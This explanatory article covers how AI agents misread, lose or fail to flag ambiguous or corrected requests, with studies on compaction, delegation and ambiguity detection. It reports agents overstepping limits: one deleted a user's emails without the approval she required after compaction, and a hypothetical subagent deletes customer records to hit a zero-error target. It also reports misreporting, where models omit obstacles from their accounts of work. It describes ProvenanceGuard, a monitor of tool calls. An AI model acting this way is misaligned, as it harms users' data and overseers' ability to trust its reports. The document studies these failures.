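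### Assumptions that outlast a correction

A correction helps only if the agent drops the old assumption and everything based on it. Experiments suggest that language models often fail to do this in conversation.

In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025), Laban, Hayashi and colleagues split 600 complete instructions into pieces and had a simulated user reveal at most one piece per message. For a maths problem about how long Jay needs to make 60 snowballs while some keep melting, the user first asked "How long before Jay's ready for the snowball fight?" and supplied the rates and the target later. Across 15 models and six kinds of task, scores averaged 39% lower than when the model got the complete instruction at once.

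The models often attempted a full answer too early, filled in the missing details themselves, and then relied on that answer when the real details arrived. Their results also became erratic, with the best and worst runs on the same instruction differing by about 50 points out of 100 on average.

Laban and colleagues tested whether repeating the user's details would help. These are the average scores on four of the tasks:

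| How the model received the details | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| In the original instruction | 93.0 | 86.8 |
| As one list in the first message | 90.9 | 84.4 |
| One per message | 59.1 | 50.4 |
| One per message, with earlier ones repeated each time | 65.3 | 61.8 |
| One per message, with a full list at the end | 76.6 | 66.5 |

Giving the model the full list at the start of a conversation worked much better than giving it the same list at the end, even though the model got an extra attempt in the second case. By the end, the conversation also contained the model's earlier answers, which included its guesses.

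According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, Laban's team repeated the tests on models released since GPT-5 and found that accuracy still fell by an average of 33%, though some models lost only 10% to 20% on Python tasks. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) extends the finding to questions that require several facts, with and without a search tool.

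Scores also depend on how the simulated user behaves. Xie, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Robustness Weaknesses in LLM Agents via Persona Evolution with Task-Integrity Constraints*, ran GPT-5.4 on three of Laban and colleagues' tasks. With the standard simulated user, it scored 90% in maths, 65% in database queries and 53% in choosing the right software commands. They then searched for ways a user could make the model fail while still giving it what it needed. With those users, the scores fell to 56%, 50% and 40%. The users were deliberately difficult, so the lower scores don't represent ordinary conversations.

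*Clarification Is Not Correction* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) looks at what remains of an assumption after a user has explicitly corrected it. In its opening example, a user wants help polishing a memo for "tomorrow's review", and the assistant assumes the review is a board meeting. The user explains that it is an engineering meeting about why a launch failed. The assistant adds the causes of the failure but keeps the upbeat tone it had chosen for the board.

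Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash were given the same information in different orders. Pro succeeded on 50% of the tasks when the clarification came first and 43% when the ambiguous request did. Flash dropped from 55% to 46%. Traces of the old interpretation were about twice as common in code as in prose. An early assumption in code can shape the data structures and everything that depends on them, so changing a line or two may not remove it. If a manager says "archive, don't delete" after an agent has written a deletion script, the agent might replace the delete command but leave in the step that discards order history.

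In a small follow-up test, Lin and colleagues told the model to discard its earlier assumptions and rebuild its answer from the clarified request. Success rose from 17.5% to 27.5%, and the traces of the old interpretation disappeared. The models are older, and one of them also graded the answers, so the effect sizes are uncertain.

It can be hard for an agent to tell which assumption to discard. *Where Did We Go Wrong?* (2026) describes an assistant that narrows down a list of flights as the user talks. It wrongly concludes that the user wants to leave before 6 p.m. and removes every later flight, including the right one. When the user rejects its suggestion, the assistant can't fix the mistake by offering the next flight on the list, so it has to find which of its earlier conclusions was wrong.

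### Ways to make assumptions visible

The simplest method is to have the agent restate the request in its own words before it starts. A restatement is useful if it fills in the vague parts. "You want me to clean up old customer records before Friday" only repeats the manager's words, while "You want me to delete customers with no order in three years" gives the manager something to correct.

Restating can also hide uncertainty. Lin and colleagues had models summarise conversations in which the user's meaning was still open, and 62.5% of the summaries presented that meaning as settled. This is a particular risk in long jobs, where the harness condenses the history and a guess can end up looking like an instruction.

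Listing assumptions makes an agent's guesses explicit. Kowal recommends asking an agent, before it answers, which decisions it will need to make and where the question has more than one meaning. In another small test, Lin and colleagues found that models committed to the wrong interpretation 40% of the time when they answered directly, 27% when they listed their assumptions first, and never when they had to ask first. Listing assumptions left about two-thirds of the errors in place, probably because the models could carry on without waiting for a reply.

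A long list is also hard to use if it doesn't show which items matter. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (Gao and Xiao, 2026) looked for the choices that mattered in ten published studies. One agent listed the choices open to a study's authors, a second rejected the invalid ones, a third ran the remaining combinations and a fourth checked the work. The published papers didn't mention most of the choices that were most likely to overturn a conclusion, so people leave important assumptions unspoken too. The method took hours of agent time and cost tens of dollars per paper. That is excessive for most requests, but an agent could do a small version by telling the manager that a two-year cutoff would select 19,000 customers and a five-year cutoff 7,000.

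**A plan shown for approval** makes the agent wait, but the plan has to reveal its reading. The manager could approve either of these:

- "Back up the table, identify old records, clean them up and run checks."
- "Permanently delete 12,000 customers who haven't ordered in three years, along with their order history."

The vague plan fits deletion, archiving and correction equally well, so approving it doesn't show which one the manager wants. The specific plan would probably alarm a manager who wanted an archive.

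The main objection to plans is that approval becomes routine. A manager who has approved twenty sensible plans has little reason to read the next one closely, and may be busy when it arrives. In Yan's experiment, even people who had written their own standing rules approved most of the overreaching actions that went ahead. They were approving single actions, so people may do better with one plan at the start of a job, while they are still thinking about what they want. They would also have fewer plans to read if agents asked for approval only when a choice was uncertain or hard to undo.

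Both lists and plans depend on the agent reporting its choices, and newer models are not always better at this. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that in two tests the new models more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex substantially reduced the omissions. An agent makes an unspoken assumption if it can't find the file with the cutoff, chooses a cutoff itself and doesn't mention that the file was missing.

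**A written specification** sets out the goal, limits and definitions in one place before work begins. Gao and Xiao's quoted-spread question shows how much a single definition can matter. But Kowal points out that a user has to know a subject well to foresee every way someone could interpret a question. DR Tulu's users often discovered which detail they had left out only after reading the wrong report.

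The agent can help by drafting the specification from the conversation for the user to correct. Laban and colleagues' models did nearly as well with a full list of details at the start as with the original instruction, which suggests giving the corrected version to an agent in a new conversation. According to The Decoder, the researchers similarly suggest having the model summarise all the requests and starting a new chat from that summary. The user should check the summary first, because Lin and colleagues' summaries often turned open questions into settled ones.

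### Tracing each action to a source

A separate program can also look for assumptions, so that the user doesn't have to rely on the agent to report them. One such program, ProvenanceGuard, checks any tool call that would change something before the call runs. A language model judges the tool, the values and the possible alternatives in turn. The program hides the agent's proposed action from the model while it looks for alternatives, because the model might otherwise just find reasons to approve that action.

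She and her colleagues compared this with asking a language model a single question about whether the proposed action was misaligned, meaning it departed from what the user intended. They tried both methods with 11 models on recorded runs from two benchmarks. The Agent-SafetyBench cases were designed to lead agents to act without necessary information, while WorkBench contained a wider mix of errors.

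| Average across 11 models | Single question | ProvenanceGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Missed a misaligned run, Agent-SafetyBench | 44.3% | 2.1% |
| Missed a misaligned run, WorkBench | 32.4% | 18.7% |
| Stopped an aligned run, Agent-SafetyBench | 10.9% | 14.5% |
| Stopped a successful run, WorkBench | 31.2% | 13.0% |

The gain on Agent-SafetyBench is large, and it held for all 11 models. The increase in unnecessary stops there wasn't statistically significant, but only 34 of the runs were aligned, so the test could easily have missed a real increase. Stopping may also have been right in some of the successful WorkBench runs, because the agent could have guessed correctly what an underspecified request meant. The checks took several seconds and cost about one cent per case, compared with 0.3 cents for the single question.

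ProvenanceGuard takes the subtask from the agent's own plan, so a plan based on a misread request can make the wrong action look well supported. In these tests, GPT-5 had to reconstruct the agents' plans because the recordings didn't include any.

The program also skips tool calls that only read data, and it accepts earlier results as a source. Suppose an agent searches for customers with no order in three years and then deletes the ones it finds. The search relies on an unstated assumption about what "old" means, but the program skips the search because it only reads data. The program then accepts the customer numbers in the deletion because they came from the search results.

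## Splitting a task into parts

An agent can understand a request correctly and still do the wrong task if it loses part of the request while dividing up the work. Decomposition means splitting a task into subtasks, which one agent can do in turn or several can share. When several share the work, a coordinating agent, or orchestrator, writes a brief for each subagent. The subagent often sees only that brief, not the original request.

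Splitting a job lets subagents work at the same time and with shorter histories, and agents told to plan explicitly also ask more questions. But each subagent's brief is a new request, and it can be vague, as the user's first message was.

Suppose the operations manager has answered the agent's questions about cleaning up the old customer records. They have agreed to move customers with no order in 36 months to the archive table, keep their order history, leave trade accounts alone, and run a trial import before Friday. The agent now understands the task correctly.

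### Briefs that change the task

The orchestrator splits the job into four subtasks: select the inactive customers, copy them to the archive, remove them from the live table and run the trial import. None of the four briefs mentions the condition on trade accounts, perhaps because it applied to the whole job and didn't look like a step. Each subagent follows its brief and finishes without an error, but the inactive trade accounts end up in the archive.

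*AppSci-Bench* (2026), which tests whether agents can build AI applications, gives an example of a detail lost between agents. An orchestrator running on Claude Opus 4.8 had to build a tool for reviewing contracts. It had the name of the field that would contain each contract, "file_data", but left it out when briefing a coding subagent, despite instructions to include relevant context. The subagent wrote code that looked for fields with other names, such as "content" and "data", so the finished tool never read the contract.

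A brief can also be too short to specify the task. If the orchestrator writes only "Archive the old customers", the subagent has to choose a cutoff, which may differ from the one the manager already chose. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes this problem in the research feature of its Claude products. The lead agent at first gave subagents vague instructions such as "research the semiconductor shortage", and the subagents duplicated one another's work. Anthropic responded by making the briefs more detailed. Lecture slides from UT Austin list the four parts of such a brief as the objective, the output, the tools and the boundaries. "Leave trade accounts alone" would go under boundaries.

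Longer briefs are also risky, because an orchestrator can add something false. In *Lost in Delegation*, Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues (2026) asked for the release year of *The Calamity Club*, a book that came out after the orchestrator's training data ended. The orchestrator assumed it was a film and told the subagent to find the year of "the most notable film or short film" with that title, so a subagent that followed the brief would have little reason to look for a book.

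### Targets that replace the goal

The manager wants a customer table that works on Friday, and an error-free trial import suggests that it will. Suppose the orchestrator tells a subagent to reduce import errors to zero. The subagent could do that by deleting the records of the 300 customers whose postcodes the new system rejects, including some who ordered last week. This resembles specification gaming, but the subagent may never have known why the orchestrator wanted zero errors.

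*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar substitution in ChatDev, a team of agents that take roles in an imaginary software company. ChatDev wrote a chess program that passed its reviewers' checks, such as whether the code compiled, but still had bugs when it ran because no agent had checked it against the rules of chess. Adding a step that compared the work with the overall objective improved ChatDev's success on a set of programming tasks by 15.6%.

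### Subtasks that don't fit together

Two subagents can also interpret the same vague term differently. Suppose one moves customer records to an archive and another moves order histories, and both briefs say only "inactive customers". The first subagent goes by the last order and picks 12,000 customers. The second goes by the last login and picks 14,000, of whom 9,000 are on the first list. The archive then contains 3,000 customers without their order histories, and 5,000 customers still in the live table have lost theirs. If both subagents had used the same definition, whichever it was, each customer's record and history would at least have stayed together.

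Disagreements like this may be common when a brief leaves a real choice open. If two of Gao and Xiao's 150 agents were picked at random, there would be a 48% chance that they had measured trading volume in different units.

### Conditions that disappear in a summary

An agent working alone can lose a condition when the harness condenses a long history into a summary, a step called compaction. The summary might include the task of archiving inactive customers and the progress so far, 7,000 of 12,000, but omit the condition about trade accounts.

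In February 2026, Summer Yue's OpenClaw agent apparently lost her instruction to wait for approval and began deleting her emails. The agent had handled a test inbox properly for weeks, according to Goldman's (2026) Fortune report, *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*. The programmer Simon Willison quotes Yue's explanation that her real inbox "was too huge and triggered compaction", during which the agent lost her instruction. The lost instruction explains the deletions better than a misread request does, since the same workflow had gone well in the test inbox.

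The details are less certain. Goldman writes that the agent deleted the entire inbox, while a machine-written summary in the OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) puts the loss at hundreds of emails. The explanation for the deletion also comes from Yue herself. She had earlier removed instructions to "be proactive" from the agent's files, and Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her saying she might have missed something.

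Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, recreated the case with an older open model, gpt-oss-120b. They told the agent to suggest emails to delete but not to act until told. They let the history reach 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), compacted it, and then sent a message such as "continue". In 100 sessions, the agent never deleted anything before compaction, but afterwards it deleted emails without approval in 30 of them.

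Only 25 of the 100 summaries included the instruction. The agent deleted emails in 2 of those 25 sessions (8%), compared with 28 of the 75 sessions where the summary left it out (37%). This is good evidence that omitting the instruction made deletion more likely, although the agent deleted nothing in most of those 75 sessions.

In wider tests, Wang and colleagues found that compaction kept only 17% of such conditions on average, and two of the simpler methods kept almost none. The tests were severe, because the researchers usually stated a condition once, at the start of a long and often unrelated history.

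Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, found much smaller losses in 44 real coding sessions from SWE-chat. The summaries kept 81% of the 269 conditions that users had stated, but the losses were uneven:

| Kind of condition | Share lost at the next compaction |
|---|---|
| What to build | 6.2% |
| How to work | 35.9% |
| What not to do or touch | 36.8% |

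An agent that forgets what it is building can often work it out from its own files. In the customer-records job, the archive table would show that the agent was archiving customers, but nothing in the database would show that the manager had said to leave out trade accounts. Salle and colleagues suggest that models write summaries to help themselves continue, which a model can do without knowing what it must leave alone. They didn't measure how often the losses in these sessions led to a bad result.

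### The arithmetic of loss

Every brief and every summary is a hand-off at which a condition can disappear. If each hand-off keeps a condition with probability *p*, independently of the others, then *n* hand-offs in a row keep it with probability *pⁿ*. For ten hand-offs at 0.95 each:

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

The condition about trade accounts would therefore have a 40% chance of being lost over ten hand-offs, even though each one looks reliable. Over 20 hand-offs, that chance would rise to 64%. The manager also set a cutoff and asked the agent to keep order histories. If losses of the three conditions were also independent of each other, all three would survive ten hand-offs only about 21% of the time.

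Whether a summary keeps one condition often depends on whether it keeps the others. For example, a summary that covers only progress and next steps could drop all three at once. If the three were always kept or dropped together, the chance of keeping them all would be 60%, not 21%.

Some conditions are also lost more easily than others. Suppose half of them survive each hand-off with probability 0.99 and half with probability 0.91. The average is still 0.95, but after ten hand-offs about 90% of the first half and 39% of the second would remain, or 65% overall. The simple calculation underestimates how many remain in this case because the conditions that are easily lost disappear early, leaving mostly those that are likely to survive.

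Salle and colleagues' results on a programming benchmark show how large the error can be. The opening message contained three rules against cheating, and each summary replaced the whole history, including that message. The first summary left out an average of 0.92 rules, so it kept 69% of them. If every later summary had kept each remaining rule with the same probability, under 3% would have been left by the tenth, but about 36% were. One reason is that the models differed greatly, with Claude Opus 4.6 leaving out an average of 0.51 rules per summary and GPT-5.3-Codex 2.73.

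If an orchestrator briefs ten subagents directly from the full request, instead of passing the request down a chain, the chance that all ten briefs contain the condition is still 60%. But an omission from one brief doesn't spread to the others.

Rereading the original request similarly keeps omissions from building up as agents brief one another. If every agent reads both the request and its brief, and overlooks the condition 5% of the time, the tenth agent still has a 95% chance of knowing about it. *RECAP* (2026), a method for training agents on long tasks, applies this to summaries by keeping the original task prompt in the context after each compaction.

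The agent would need to keep the agreed version of the operations manager's request, including everything the manager added later. The first message alone wouldn't be enough, because its nine words mentioned neither trade accounts nor 36 months. Wang and colleagues tried a similar method, using a separate program to extract the user's conditions and attach them to each summary. This preserved more than 90% of the conditions.

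An agent may not follow a condition even when it can see it. When Wang and colleagues repeated the instruction about deletions right after compaction, the number of sessions with unapproved deletions fell from 30 to 13.

### How often teams of agents lose the task

Cemri and colleagues produced MAST (Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy), a list of 14 ways in which teams of agents fail and the source of some of the runs that Barke and colleagues re-examined. Six experts first studied about 150 runs to draw up the list. A language model then labelled 1,642 runs from seven systems, mostly on programming and maths tasks. Its labels agreed fairly well with those of human experts (a Cohen's kappa of 0.77). These are the failures closest to losing the task:

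| Failure | Share |
|---|---|
| Disobeyed the task specification | 11.8% |
| Drifted away from the task | 7.4% |
| Went ahead on a wrong assumption instead of asking | 6.8% |
| Lost earlier context | 2.8% |
| Ignored another agent's input | 1.9% |
| Withheld information that another agent needed | 0.85% |

The 14 shares add up to 100%, so they appear to be shares of all the failures found, not of the runs. The six in the table make up just under a third of those failures, but that is not an estimate of how often decomposition changes the task. For example, a user asked ChatDev for a word game without a fixed word bank, and it produced one with a fixed list. One agent may have left the condition out of a message, or another may have read it and ignored it, and either would count as disobeying the specification.

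Withholding information may look rare partly because it is hard to identify. In one run, an agent responsible for a phone app didn't tell its supervisor what format the username needed, the supervisor didn't ask, and the logins kept failing. Cemri and colleagues acknowledge that missing information can look much the same whether one agent withheld it, another ignored it or the system lost it.

Most of these runs used GPT-4o or other models from 2024 and early 2025. *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail* (Sebin, Jha and colleagues, 2026) applied the same list to 310 runs in which newer models diagnosed faults in computer systems. GPT-OSS-120B lost earlier context in 24% of its runs and Kimi-K2 in 7%, while Gemini-3-Flash never did. These are shares of runs, so they aren't comparable with MAST's 2.8%.

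Stojanovska and colleagues took a more direct approach and compared the same models with and without delegation. The tasks were lists of separate facts, such as the release years of five books, so a brief needed very little context. An orchestrator could not search the web itself. Averaged over four models and four sets of questions, accuracy was:

| Set-up | Facts from before the models' training cutoff | Facts from after it |
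|---|---|---|
| One agent with web search | 77% | 75% |
| Orchestrator free to delegate | 74% | 64% |
| Orchestrator required to delegate | 77% | 66% |

Delegation barely lowered scores when the orchestrator could already have information on the subject, but lowered them by 9 to 11 percentage points when it couldn't. The teams did worse on recent facts even though their combined search limit was higher. False additions like the one about *The Calamity Club* explain part of the gap, but information also got lost on the way back to the orchestrator. In one run, a subagent didn't report that a website had blocked it, and the orchestrator kept sending requests that hit the same block.

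### Ambiguity that appears during the work

Even a complete brief can become ambiguous once the work starts. The subagent moving the customers may find two archive tables, one from 2023 and one with no date. The manager probably didn't know there were two, so nobody could have chosen between them at the start.

*When Search Agents Should Ask* (Tao, Deng and colleagues, 2026) introduces DiscoBench, a benchmark that tests what agents do when they reach an ambiguous detail during a search. It has 211 questions, most of them in Chinese, and each takes a series of searches to answer. The researchers made one to three details in each question vague, for a total of 463 ambiguous points. When an agent reaches one, its search returns several candidates or no valid result. The agent can then search again, ask a simulated user for a clue, or answer.

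The researchers compared how nine models fared on a common set of 146 ambiguous points:

| What the agent did | Points passed |
|---|---|
| Searched, then asked | 93.4% |
| Guessed directly | 56.5% |
| Searched repeatedly, then guessed | 51.9% |

Eight of the nine models did worse when they searched repeatedly than when they guessed directly, though often by only a few points. This doesn't show that searching made the guesses worse, because agents may search more in harder cases. Tao and colleagues think an agent that keeps searching has often noticed several candidates but doesn't ask the user about them. More searching can't help if only the user knows which candidate is right. For example, reading both archive tables more closely might not tell the subagent which one the manager wants.

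The success rate for asking is probably higher than it would be in practice, because the researchers kept only ambiguities that a single clue could resolve, and the simulated user always had the clue. A real manager might have to ask a colleague about the two tables.

Small differences at each ambiguous point add up over a long task. If the chances of passing each point were independent, an agent that guessed directly would pass all three points in the 85 three-point questions about 18% of the time, compared with 81% for one that searched and then asked. The best model answered 43.1% of the 211 questions correctly when it had no hint that a question might be ambiguous, and 71.4% on versions without the ambiguity.

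## Detecting that a request is unclear

An agent can't ask about an ambiguity it hasn't noticed, and its confidence may not reveal one. Suppose the agent cleaning up the old customer records takes "clean up" to mean delete. It can be very sure of its work because it knows how to back up the table, write the deletion query and check the result. But it never considered that the manager might want the records archived, so its confidence isn't evidence that the manager wanted them deleted.

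According to *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026), users rarely know what a model lacks, so they may not point it out.

Agents probably notice some gaps more easily than others. Huang and colleagues estimated how much better agents would do if they received the information they asked for. The estimated gain in success was 17.4 percentage points larger when a request left out the goal than when it stated the goal ambiguously, perhaps because a missing goal is hard to overlook. But agents did 34 points worse when a restriction was missing than when it was ambiguous, and answers to their questions would have closed almost none of that gap.

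### What is meant and how to do it

An agent can be unsure what the manager means, or unsure how to do something it has understood. Only uncertainty about meaning calls for a question about the request:

| | The agent knows how to do the work | The agent doesn't know how |
|---|---|---|
| **The meaning is clear** | Start work | Read the documentation or run a test |
| **The meaning is unclear** | Ask the user | Ask, but expect problems afterwards |

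Zhang and Choi (2025) similarly write in *Clarify When Necessary* that the best time to ask is when the user's intent is unclear but the model would know the right response once the user explained it. They call ambiguity "aleatoric" uncertainty, meaning it comes from randomness, and a model's ignorance "epistemic" uncertainty. Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, cites an objection to using these terms for agents. The manager's meaning looks like randomness if the agent can't ask about it, and like missing knowledge if it can.

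### Missed gaps and false alarms

A detector can miss an unclear request or flag a clear one. Recall is the share of unclear requests that it flags, and precision is the share of flagged requests that are unclear. The F1 score combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Accuracy, the share of all requests that the detector classifies correctly, is misleading when most requests are clear. *AmbiK* (Ivanova, Bakaeva et al., 2025) cites an estimate that clarifications make up about 4% of spontaneous conversation and 11% of interactions where someone is following instructions. These figures suggest that a minority of requests are unclear, but they don't show how many, because people let some unclear remarks pass.

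Suppose 50 requests in 1,000 are unclear. One detector never flags anything. Another catches 80% of the unclear requests and wrongly flags 10% of the clear ones. The last column gives results for this second detector on a benchmark where half the requests are unclear:

| | Never flags (50 of 1,000 unclear) | Flags some (50 of 1,000 unclear) | Flags some (500 of 1,000 unclear) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed gaps | 50 | 10 | 100 |
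| False alarms | 0 | 95 | 50 |
| Accuracy | 95% | 89.5% | 85% |
| Precision | – | 30% | 89% |
| Recall | 0% | 80% | 80% |
| F1 | 0 | 0.43 | 0.84 |

The useless detector has the highest accuracy. In ordinary use, 70% of the other detector's questions would be unnecessary, although it looks precise on the balanced benchmark. Most of the tests below use balanced sets, so the precision they report would probably also be lower in ordinary use.

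### Asking the model whether a request is clear

The simplest method is to ask the model whether the request is ambiguous. Zhang, Qin and colleagues (2024) tested this in *CLAMBER* with five models of the time, including ChatGPT running GPT-3.5. They built a set of about 12,000 queries in eight categories, such as words with two meanings, unclear pronouns and missing dates, and tested the models on 3,600 of them. They averaged the results over three versions of the prompt.

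ChatGPT did best, but its average accuracy was only 54%. The smaller models tended to call most queries ambiguous, including the clear ones. On unclear pronouns, Llama 2 70B scored exactly 50% on a balanced set, with an F1 of 0.33 averaged over the ambiguous and clear classes, the same scores a program would get by giving every query the same label.

ChatGPT made the opposite error on contradictions. Its accuracy there was 38%, and 82% of its errors were contradictory queries that it called clear. Only half the queries in that category were contradictory, so it must have missed nearly all of them. Zhang, Qin and colleagues suggest that its training had pushed it to answer every query.

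Telling the models to analyse the query first didn't reliably help. ChatGPT's accuracy rose from 54% to 57%, but Llama 2 13B's fell from 55% to 51%, and its confidence became a worse guide to whether it was right. These models are old, so their scores tell us little about current ones, but both kinds of error still occur.

Matsnev tested a more careful version of the question on newer models working as agents. At every step, the agent gives two scores from 0 to 1. The first, request uncertainty, is 0 if the goal has exactly one correct interpretation, 0.5 if the user probably has a preference they didn't state, and 1 if critical details are missing. The second, action confidence, is how likely the next action is to make progress. If request uncertainty reaches 0.5, the agent must ask for clarification.

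If an agent reports only one confidence score, a score of 0.4 could mean that it is struggling to choose among similar shirts or that it doesn't know what colour the user wants. Matsnev compared the two-score method with two single-score methods, one of which kept earlier scores in the agent's history. All the agents could ask for clarification and were prompted to do so if the goal was ambiguous.

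The tests used a simulated shop, WebShop, and a text-based household, ALFWorld. Matsnev took 100 tasks from each and removed details from half of them, such as a product's colour or the object the agent had to move. Averaged over five models, the F1 scores were:

| Method | Shopping | Household |
|---|---|---|
| One confidence score | 0.18 | 0.39 |
| One score, kept in the history | 0.21 | 0.50 |
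| Separate scores for request and action | 0.46 | 0.68 |
| Asking about every request (calculated) | 0.67 | 0.67 |

Separating the scores clearly helped, but the two-score method still did worse in the shop than an agent that asks every time (last row), and about as well in the household. When half the requests are incomplete, asking every time gives a precision of 50% and a recall of 100%, for an F1 of 0.67. GLM-4.7 was the only model to beat that score in the shop, with 0.76.

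Some agents in the shop did worse than chance at telling complete requests from incomplete ones. With the two-score method, GPT-OSS-120B classified only 21% of the requests correctly, so it mostly asked about complete requests and didn't ask about incomplete ones. This may be because an incomplete request, such as one for a shirt under $30, can look complete, while a complete request, such as one for a black leather item in a particular size, can be hard to match, and the agent may ask when its search fails.

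The threshold trades one error for the other. These are GPT-5.1's results on household tasks:

| Asks when request uncertainty reaches | Recall | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 62% | 10% of its questions |
| 0.5 | 48% | 6% of its questions |
| 0.75 | 4% | Almost none |

The extra scoring may also distract agents from the task. Across Matsnev's five benchmarks, average success was 28.6% with one score, 27.8% when the agent kept that score in its history, and 27.0% with two scores. Matsnev attributes the decline to models spending their reasoning on whether the goal is clear. These average differences are small enough to be due to chance, though GPT-5.1's success on simulated websites fell much more, from 32% to 19%. The models were also overconfident, so a reported confidence of 0.9 didn't mean a 90% chance of success.

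### Sampling several readings

Another method has the agent state its reading of the request several times, with some randomness in how the model picks its words. A program then measures how much the readings vary, so the model doesn't have to judge itself.

Suppose ten samples of the manager's request produce six readings that say delete, three that say archive and one that says correct. The entropy of the readings is

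H = −Σ *pᵢ* log₂ *pᵢ*

where *pᵢ* is the share of samples with reading *i*. For shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1:

H = 0.6 × 0.737 + 0.3 × 1.737 + 0.1 × 3.322 ≈ 1.30 bits

Ten identical readings would have an entropy of 0 bits, and three equally common readings would have 1.58 bits. An entropy of 1.30 bits is as uncertain as a choice between about two and a half equally likely readings. The agent asks the user to clarify when the entropy is above a threshold that its developers choose.

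It matters what the program samples. If a model answers "How many Grammy Awards does Whitney Houston have?" ten times and gives several different numbers, it may not know the number, or it may be switching between awards and nominations. Zhang and Choi designed a method called Intent-Sim to isolate the second problem:

1. The model writes a clarifying question, such as whether the user means awards won or nominations.
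2. The model plays the user and answers that question ten times.
3. A second model groups answers that mean the same thing.
4. The program computes the entropy of the groups.

In one example, 80% of the simulated users meant awards won and 20% meant nominations, which gives an entropy of 0.72 bits. The model can calculate this without information about how many awards Houston won.

Zhang and Choi tested Intent-Sim on question answering, translation and judging whether one sentence follows from another, using GPT-3 and two Llama 2 models. Each method they compared chose a fixed percentage of the inputs to clarify, and GPT-3.5, which was given the possible interpretations, wrote the clarifying questions and answers. Clarifying a random 30% of the inputs would be expected to produce 30% of the available improvement. On question answering with GPT-3, clarifying the 30% that Intent-Sim chose produced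 49%.

That was its best result at that budget. In four of the six combinations of task and model, Intent-Sim did worse at one or more budgets than random choice would on average. The researchers also measured how often it ranked an input that clarification would help above one that clarification wouldn't help. Guessing gives 0.5, and Intent-Sim got between 0.50 and 0.63. It beat the other methods in four of the six combinations, but on question answering with GPT-3 it got 0.628, compared with 0.625 for simply sampling the model's answers.

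Their experiments also show why ambiguity alone is a poor reason to ask for clarification. "She's from Boston" could refer to Boston, Georgia, but it usually refers to Boston, Massachusetts. Clarification raised GPT-3's score by 18 points when the researchers counted every interpretation of a question equally, but by 10 points when they used samples of what people had meant, because the model could often guess the usual meaning without asking.

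Ten is also a small number of samples. In the 2023 version of the paper, Zhang and Choi noted that many inputs had the same estimated entropy. If the manager's real meaning appears in 10% of samples on average, there is a 35% chance that none of the ten will include it (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35).

More samples can't reveal a reading that the model never produces. All of Gao and Xiao's Opus agents chose the same measure of market efficiency, so the entropy of their choices would have been zero. *Knowing What's Missing* (2025) instead asks a model several times what information is missing, combines the answers into one claim, and then checks that claim.

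### Measuring what clarification would settle

A third method compares how much an agent's actions vary before and after clarification. The amount of uncertainty that clarification would remove is

I(Y;C|X) = H(Y|X) − E[H(Y|X,C)]

- X is the request, together with whatever context the agent has.
- Y is what the agent does.
- C is the clarification, such as the manager's answer to "Delete, archive or correct?"
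- H(Y|X) is the entropy of the agent's actions when it has only the request.
- H(Y|X,C) is the entropy of its actions once it also has a particular clarification.
- E is the average over the possible clarifications, weighted by how likely each one is.
- I(Y;C|X) is the difference, known as the conditional mutual information.

Suppose the agent chooses to delete, archive or correct with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. It also can't tell which of two date fields records a customer's last order, so it uses each one half the time, whichever operation it chooses. Its actions have a total entropy of 2.30 bits. Once the manager says which operation to use, 1 bit remains, because the agent still has to pick a date field:

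I(Y;C|X) = 2.30 − 1.00 = 1.30 bits

The manager's answer would remove 1.30 bits of uncertainty, and the database documentation might resolve the rest. If the manager had already said "archive", asking the same question would remove none, even though the agent would still be unsure about the dates.

To estimate these quantities, a program can have a model write several clarified versions of the request and run each one several times. The variation across all the runs gives H(Y|X), and the average variation within each version gives the uncertainty that would remain after clarification. Matsnev describes an existing method of this kind, input clarification ensembling. Five versions with ten runs each would take 50 runs, and an agent might need to repeat this at later steps, which would be slow and expensive. The result also depends on the model generating the right clarifications. If none of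 its versions mentions an archive, the estimate leaves that possibility out. Developers can also use the reduction in uncertainty from clarification as a reward when they train agents to ask questions.

### Keeping every plausible option

Conformal prediction uses past cases to decide how many options an agent should keep open. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, applied it to robots in a system called KnowNo. If someone tells the robot to put the bowl in the microwave and there are two bowls on the counter, it should ask which one, especially if one of them is metal. The method works as follows:

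1. The model proposes four possible next actions, and the program adds "an option not listed here".
2. The model gives each option a probability.
3. Beforehand, the researchers collect 400 situations in which they know the right option. For each, they calculate 1 minus the probability that the model gave that option.
4. They sort these 400 scores and choose a cutoff according to how often they want the robot to succeed.
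5. The robot keeps every option whose probability is at least 1 minus the cutoff. If only one remains, the robot does it, and otherwise it asks.

For a target success rate of 85%, the basic cutoff is the 341st lowest score, because 0.85 × 401 rounds up to 341. Suppose that score is 0.75, so the robot keeps options with a probability of at least 0.25. An agent using the same rule on the customer records might assign probabilities of 0.55 to delete, 0.30 to archive and 0.10 to correct. It would keep both delete and archive, so it would ask which one the user meant. With a lower target success rate, the probability threshold might rise to 0.40. Only delete would remain, and the agent would delete the records without asking.

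The guarantee is that

P(*y* ∈ C(*x*)) ≥ 1 − ε

where *x* is a new situation, *y* is the right option, C(*x*) is the set of options the robot keeps, and ε is the failure rate that its users accept. If a person then picks the right option whenever the robot asks, the robot should succeed in at least 1 − ε of new situations. Ren and colleagues adjust the cutoff so that this holds for 99% of the sets of 400 situations they might have collected.

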